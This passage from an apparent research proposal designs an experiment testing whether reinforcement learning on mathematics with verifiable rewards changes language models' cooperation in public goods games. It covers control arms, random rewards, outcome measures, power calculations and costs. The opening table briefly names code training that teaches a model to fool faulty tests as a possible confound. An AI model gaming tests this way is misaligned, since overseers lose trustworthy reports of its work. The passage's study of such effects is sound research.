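| Mathematics and random-reward | Whether correct answers earn the reward | Habits that produce correct answers, such as careful calculation or ignoring the story |
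| Factual and untrained | Training on checked answers without formal content | Reward-seeking, or a habit of treating every prompt as a test question |
| Mathematics and factual | Formal content | Something specific to formal problem solving |
| Code and mathematics | The subject and the checking program | Something specific to code, such as learning to fool faulty tests |

The factual arm is the hardest to build. Kojic and colleagues included 22,500 multiple-choice knowledge questions in the training of Mellum 2's direct-answer version, but researchers would have to remove those on mathematics and computer science. Kojic and colleagues also found that too much multiple-choice practice can make a model worse at following instructions. Such practice might also change how a model handles labelled options, which most of the games use. Training on questions with short written answers would avoid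 that problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows that similar training works even on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model learned to answer factual questions with a search tool, and its average share of exactly correct answers rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward. Partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact answers, but the mathematics arm gives no partial credit, so giving it in the factual arm would make the arms differ in reward as well as subject.

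Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but they can still raise a model's mathematics scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they raised one Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for real rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain from random rewards to answers the model had memorised, since these rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated calculations. Another explanation is that clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model, favours answers the model already tends to give, though *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this.

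Memorised answers can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained eight copies of one OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards. Four copies' scores rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four changed little on average. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

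The random-reward arm may therefore include some copies that became good at mathematics by luck. If cooperation falls only in those copies, their new skill is a more likely cause than the extra updates. If it falls in every copy in the arm, the updates are the better explanation. Open training data also lets researchers check whether the model has already seen the problems.

### Keeping the arms comparable

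Every trained arm should receive the same number of updates and have the same limit on answer length. The limit must also be long enough for the problems. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used RLVR to correct faults in a model that reasons in Greek. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 90% of the model's answers were cut off and received no reward for correctness, so the training mainly taught it to finish in time and use the right format. They raised the limit to 1,536 tokens.

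Answers can differ in length even under the same limit, because mathematics problems usually take more working than simple factual questions. Researchers could choose factual questions that need several steps, then check that average lengths stay close throughout training. They should also choose problems that the starting checkpoint solves about equally often in each arm, because it learns nothing from groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong.

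Researchers should choose the final training update in advance and test every copy at that point, since reporting one run at its best checkpoint may have widened the gap between He and colleagues' two runs. Testing very early in training is also risky. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), coding scores after one pass through the data ranged from 7.3% to 73.2% across differently trained copies, mostly because some had learned the answer format faster. A game reply in the wrong format should count as missing, not as a refusal to contribute, and researchers should report how often this happens in each arm.

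The mathematics and code versions of Olmo 3 RL-Zero can't replace new training runs. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that the number of updates behind the final released checkpoint is undocumented, so researchers comparing the final checkpoints can't be sure that the two versions received the same amount of training.

### Outcomes chosen before training

The main outcome should be the contribution rate in the four-player public goods game played once, with a return of 0.5 and no stated goal. Each copy would play under, say, six wordings. All prompts would use neutral labels, and half would list contributing first. The persona experiments by Ye and colleagues show why one wording isn't enough. Researchers should publish the result for each wording as well as the average.

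Other tests would help to explain a change in the main outcome:

- **Understanding.** Each copy calculates payoffs for several cases, plays with the full payoff table in the prompt, and plays a version with a return of 1.25, in which contributing is best even for a selfish player.
- **Beliefs.** In a separate conversation, each copy estimates how many partners will contribute. In another, it plays after reading that 20% or 80% of players usually do.
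- **Goals.** The prompt asks for the largest possible total for the group, or for the player alone.
- **Assurance game.** A copy that has learned to avoid anything resembling cooperation would join less often here, while a selfish copy that expects others to join would still do so.
- **Repeated games.** Each copy plays against fixed programs as well as copies of itself, because self-play can magnify a small change.

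Liu and colleagues provide a ready-made set of games. Their one-shot tests cover 84 payoff combinations with 20 answers each, or 1,680 answers per checkpoint. Their results also show why researchers shouldn't average final-round and continuing games together. In the resource game, telling models that play would probably continue and that they should aim for long-run points raised restraint by 15 points on average compared with announcing a final round. In the public goods game, the same change made almost no difference.

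The realistic task should present the same trade-off without mentioning points or a game. Suppose four coding agents each have an hour to repair a different program, and one of them finds a fault in the tools they share. Writing up a solution would take it 10 minutes and save each of the others 10 minutes. It should write up the solution if it values another agent's minute at more than a third of its own, which is also the threshold in the public goods game. If a copy contributes less in the game but still writes up the solution in this task, the training has probably changed how it interprets games.

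If researchers write down the rules in advance, they can't choose the most striking of these results afterwards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set theirs before the first training update, including a rule to withdraw any result that their random-reward arm matched. That arm gave a useful comparison, since random rewards only reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24.1% to 22.1%, while ordinary RLVR cut it to 2.5%. But they trained only one copy of the model per arm, even though they had already found large differences between repeated fine-tuning runs.

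### Reasoning on and off

Each copy should play both with and without written reasoning. If the mathematics copies contribute less only when they write out their reasoning, the cause may be that they write more or that they reason differently. Requiring all copies to write the same amount would separate these explanations. If the mathematics copies also contribute less without written reasoning, the training has changed their immediate response.

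Researchers should also repeat the comprehension questions in both modes, since switching off reasoning can impair a model's understanding.

A further test would swap the reasoning of two copies of the model, one trained on mathematics and one not. The untrained copy would read the trained copy's reasoning, with the final choice removed, and then make its own choice. The trained copy would do the same with the untrained copy's reasoning. If each copy then chooses as the other did, the training has mainly changed what the model writes before it decides.

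### How many answers and how many copies

Suppose a trained copy contributes 62% of the time and an untrained one 67%, roughly the rates in Nemotron-Cascade after and before its formal training. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.05² ≈ 1,430

independent answers from each. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A model can produce that many answers quickly, but they only show that these two copies differ. Another copy trained on the same mathematics might contribute 70% of the time.

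To learn about the training itself, researchers have to treat each trained copy as one observation. If the contribution rates of copies within an arm have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two trained arms takes

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 5² ≈ 16

copies per arm. This assumes that each copy answers often enough for its own rate to be precise. With 1,000 answers per copy, the number rises only to about 17, but with 100 answers it rises to about 30.

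Collecting more answers from each trained copy of a model can't make up for training too few copies. Suppose that mathematics and factual training have the same average effect, and researchers train one copy on each and collect 1,430 answers from each copy. The usual calculation would give a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference, but variation between copies raises the true figure to about 7.3. Using the smaller figure, the researchers would wrongly find a significant difference more than 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues similarly treat each simulation run, not each decision within it, as one observation.

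Nobody has measured how much cooperation varies between copies of a model trained the same way, so the 5-point figure is an assumption. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the standard deviation across three training runs was mostly between 1 and 3 points, but reached 6.9 on code. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

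The required number of copies depends heavily on the standard deviation between copies. The two runs by He and colleagues differed by 16 points on unfamiliar games, which would imply a standard deviation of about 11 points and require 80 copies per arm. A pilot with eight copies of the mathematics arm would help, though a measured standard deviation of 5 would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 to 10. Random rewards may need their own pilot, because the copies trained by Mao and colleagues varied so widely.

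The figure of 16 copies per arm also assumes a single main comparison, which should be mathematics training against factual training. With a strict correction for three main comparisons, the test would need about 21 copies per arm. Showing that the effect differs by 5 points between the two starting checkpoints would take about 31, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of four groups.

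### Reading the results

The table compares the mathematics copies with the factual copies, at equal reasoning lengths.

| Explanation | Public goods game, no stated goal | With the payoff table in the prompt | Told to maximise the group's total | Realistic task | Comprehension questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better comprehension | Higher or lower | Gap mostly disappears | Mathematics copies choose correctly more often | Little change if the trade-off is easy to understand | Higher scores |
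| Changed disposition | Lower | Gap remains | Both contribute | Less help for others | Similar scores |
| Different reading of the prompt | Lower | Gap remains | Both contribute | No change | Similar scores |
| No effect on play | No meaningful gap | No meaningful gap | No meaningful gap | No meaningful gap | Similar or higher scores |

The test relies heavily on the realistic task to distinguish a changed disposition from a different reading of the prompt. A copy might treat that task as an exercise too, so researchers should also read its reasoning and vary the story. Suppose the mathematics copies say they expect less cooperation, but contribute as much as the factual copies when both are told that 80% of players contribute. Lower expectations would then explain a drop in their contributions better than a loss of concern for others would.

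To show that the training has no effect, researchers should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example those under 5 points, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. A statistically nonsignificant result alone does not rule out larger differences. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a true effect of zero, about 17 copies per arm would give an 80% chance of ruling them out. Researchers must also confirm that the mathematics copies improved at mathematics, since unsuccessful training would produce the same result.

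An experiment could well produce a mixture of these patterns. If half of the fall disappears when the prompt includes the payoff table, and the rest also appears in the realistic task, better comprehension and a changed disposition could both have contributed.

### Costs and open recipes

Small RLVR runs are now cheap enough to repeat. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used about 78 GPU-hours per arm to train on 2,000 prompts, with eight answers to each. The test would train 16 copies in each of the four trained arms from each of two starting checkpoints, for a total of 128 runs and about 10,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $20,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, or $23,000 at the price of about $2.30 in GPUPriceBook's *How much does it cost to train an LLM in 2026?* (2026). The actual cost would probably be higher, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos used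 newer B200 chips and trained only a small set of added parameters.

However, runs that short might not teach enough mathematics. Their model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 to 3.5 points, less than the gap between their repeated fine-tuning runs. One pass through the 13,300 mathematics problems prepared for Olmo 3 RL-Zero would take almost seven times as long at the same rate, raising the cost of the full experiment to over $130,000. For comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think model was produced by extending reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

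A first test could use existing checkpoints and require no new training. *BODHI* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on worked mathematical solutions, continued from the same checkpoints with RLVR on mathematics, and released the intermediate versions. Researchers could give these models the public goods game before and after RLVR. The released models include no factual or random-reward arm, so the result couldn't show that mathematics caused a change, but it would help researchers choose payoffs and wordings for the full experiment.
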